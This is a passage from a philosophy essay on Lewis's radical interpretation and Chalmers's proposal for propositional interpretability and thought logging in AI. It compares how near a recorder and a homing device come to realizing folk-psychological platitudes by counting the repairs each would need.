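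Principles of humanity are harder to apply to a machine. A basic desire for mud makes no sense in a person, but it might be sensible to attribute one to a robot built to collect samples from a river bed. Elliott expects that Lewis would have allowed Martians different basic desires from ours. We could make the same allowance for the robot, but each allowance removes a constraint, so more interpretations fit equally well.

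Representation theorems in decision theory suggest how a person's preferences might settle the matter. If the preferences meet certain conditions, only one assignment of probabilities and values represents them (apart from the choice of scale). Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that the existing theorems can't vindicate radical interpretation, and Elliott replies that Lewis didn't need them to. Elliott also draws the opposite lesson from the theorems, that outside idealized conditions several assignments can represent the same preferences.

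Finding out someone's preferences also requires assumptions about his beliefs. In one of Elliott's examples, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To test his second preference, we might prevent him from changing lanes and see what he does. But once he learns that he can't change lanes, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice then reflects a new belief and doesn't show what he preferred before.

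### Interpreting AI systems

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats Lewis's problem about Karl as a version of a current problem in AI research. Interpretability researchers try to explain AI systems in terms people can understand, often by examining the systems' internal mechanisms. Chalmers argues that they need to identify the propositions a system represents and its attitudes to them, not only the concepts it uses. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

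Chalmers proposes thought logging, a long-term project to produce a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. Such a log lists attitudes one at a time, but the evidence for each entry may depend on others. With bets like those in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a model with a higher degree of belief and a stronger aversion to losses can behave exactly like one with less of both. If the bets were our only evidence, a log could contain either pair of entries, but not the degree of belief from one pair and the aversion from the other.

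Researchers with full access to a network can use its internal states as well as its bets. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, who allowed an interpreter only the facts about behaviour, with Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts. A researcher who can record every number in a network is closer to Lewis's starting point than anyone studying a human being. If she found one internal quantity that changed with the evidence but not with the payoffs, and another that did the reverse, she would have a reason to prefer one of the two pairs. She would still be using platitudes about what beliefs and desires respond to, because the recordings alone wouldn't show which quantity represented belief and which represented desire.

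Chalmers also suggests that interpreters could use broader categories than belief and desire. A thermostat may not believe or want anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. In these terms, we can say that the recorder has representations but no goals, without deciding whether its store contains beliefs. This helps us describe the recorder, but not determine how close it comes to having beliefs in the ordinary sense.

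### Counting repairs

To compare the recorder with the homing device, we need a measure of how near each comes to realizing the theory. One simple possibility, which is only an illustration and which Lewis does not propose, is to count the separate repairs a system would need to satisfy every platitude. Counting repairs reverses Lewis's procedure, which corrects the theory until it is true of the system as it stands.

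The recorder fails P4, P5 and P6 all because it has no desires, so one repair could fix all three failures. Suppose an engineer adds a single unit that monitors the recorder's battery, sets a goal when the charge is low, searches the store for a way to reach the goal, and controls motors and the camera. The recorder would then act on its desires (P4), form them in response to its needs (P5) and look out for what it wanted (P6).

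The homing device fails P2, P3 and P5 for different reasons, so it needs three repairs, none of which could replace another. They are a channel that lets its sensors change the map, a program that draws conclusions from the map, and a connection between its battery gauge and its goal register.

On this measure the recorder is closer to a full realization, because it needs one repair and the homing device needs three. The two machines tie on a plain count, and the minimum, the geometric mean and the Choquet integral with its original weights all rank the homing device higher. Those three rules penalize the recorder for having an empty role, while the repair count treats the empty role as one fault, however many platitudes mention it.

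The example shows that we can double count failures as well as successes. An examiner who notes that the recorder never acts on a desire, never forms one and never looks out for what it desires has counted one fact three times. If she is using the score as evidence for something else, such as consciousness, she should give the second and third failures much less weight than the first, just as she would discount several successes with a common cause.

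On the constitutive reading, the recorder's three failures still count separately, as do the homing device's successes on P4 and P6. The recorder lacks three parts of what the theory describes, even if one unit would supply them all. The repair count measures how much we would have to change. Needing only a small change does not mean that something partly fits the theory, just as a bridegroom who has only to sign the register is not partly married.

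### What counts as one repair

The repair count also makes some cases look too similar. In the table, the machine without senses has cameras that don't work but still turn towards where it expects to find things, and its other connections are sound.

| System | Platitudes it fails | Repairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person who fails only P6 | 1 | 1 (a link from desire to looking) |
| Weather Watcher whose desires come from its needs | 2 | 1 (a body it can move) |
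| Machine without working senses | 2 | 1 (working cameras) |
| Recorder that needs power | 3 | 1 (a unit for desire) |
| Homing device | 3 | 3 (a channel, a program and a connection) |

The recorder gets the same score as a person who has beliefs and desires and fails only to look out for what she wants. Correcting her case takes a small change, but correcting the recorder's means adding a whole kind of mental state. In the detective's story, correcting a fast clock and removing a conspirator who never existed might each count as one correction, but removing the conspirator leaves a very different story.

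We could allow for this by measuring the size of each repair. If size is the number of platitudes that the repair makes true, the recorder's single repair has size three and the homing device's repairs have a total size of three, which is the same result as the plain count. If size is the cost of the work, the result depends on the state of engineering, so a cheap new component could bring the recorder nearer to having a mind without any change to the recorder itself.

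Without a measure of size, we need a rule for what counts as one repair. If any single addition counts, a stone is one repair away from realizing the theory, because we could attach a complete robot to it. We could count the robot as many mechanisms, but then the unit for desire might also count as several, since an engineer might build it from a battery monitor, a goal register and a planning program. Counting these separately gives the recorder three repairs, the same number as the homing device.

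The recorder's lead also depends on our having added desire as a single unit and belief in separate parts. Suppose the engineer can move working parts from one machine to the other. She could replace the homing device's map with the recorder's store and inference program, which would correct P2 and P3 together, and then connect the battery gauge to the goal register to correct P5. Or she could give the recorder the homing device's goal register and motors, which would correct P4 and P6 together, and then make the same connection to correct P5. If the store can guide the motors without further work, each machine needs two repairs, and the two machines end up much the same.

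Forbidding her to replace a part that already works would restore the difference, because the homing device would have to keep its map and would again need three repairs. But the measure would violate monotonicity, as dropping the platitudes about an empty role did. If someone erased the map, a new store with its own inference program would correct P2, P3 and P4 at once, leaving only P5. The damaged device would then need two repairs and the undamaged one three. The number of repairs therefore depends on how we divide mechanisms, much as the number of platitudes depends on how we divide sentences.

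There is also no obvious way to turn the number of repairs into a score between 0 and 1. We could divide the number of working mechanisms by the number there would be after the repairs, but that score depends on how we split each machine into mechanisms. The recorder has a camera, a store and an inference program, so it has three of an eventual four mechanisms and scores 0.75. The homing device has sensors, a map and a goal register, so it has three of an eventual six and scores 0.5. Yet the repaired machines would satisfy exactly the same platitudes, and their totals would differ only because we split them up differently.

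Comparing whole assignments is better suited to deciding, for example, that a particular state of Karl's is his belief that it is raining, or to ranking several interpretations of him. Even a ranking may be incomplete. Lewis allows in his postscripts that the best schemes of interpretation may be incomparable, meaning that none is better than another but they are not equally good either. The recorder and the homing device may also be incomparable, since each lacks much of what the other has.
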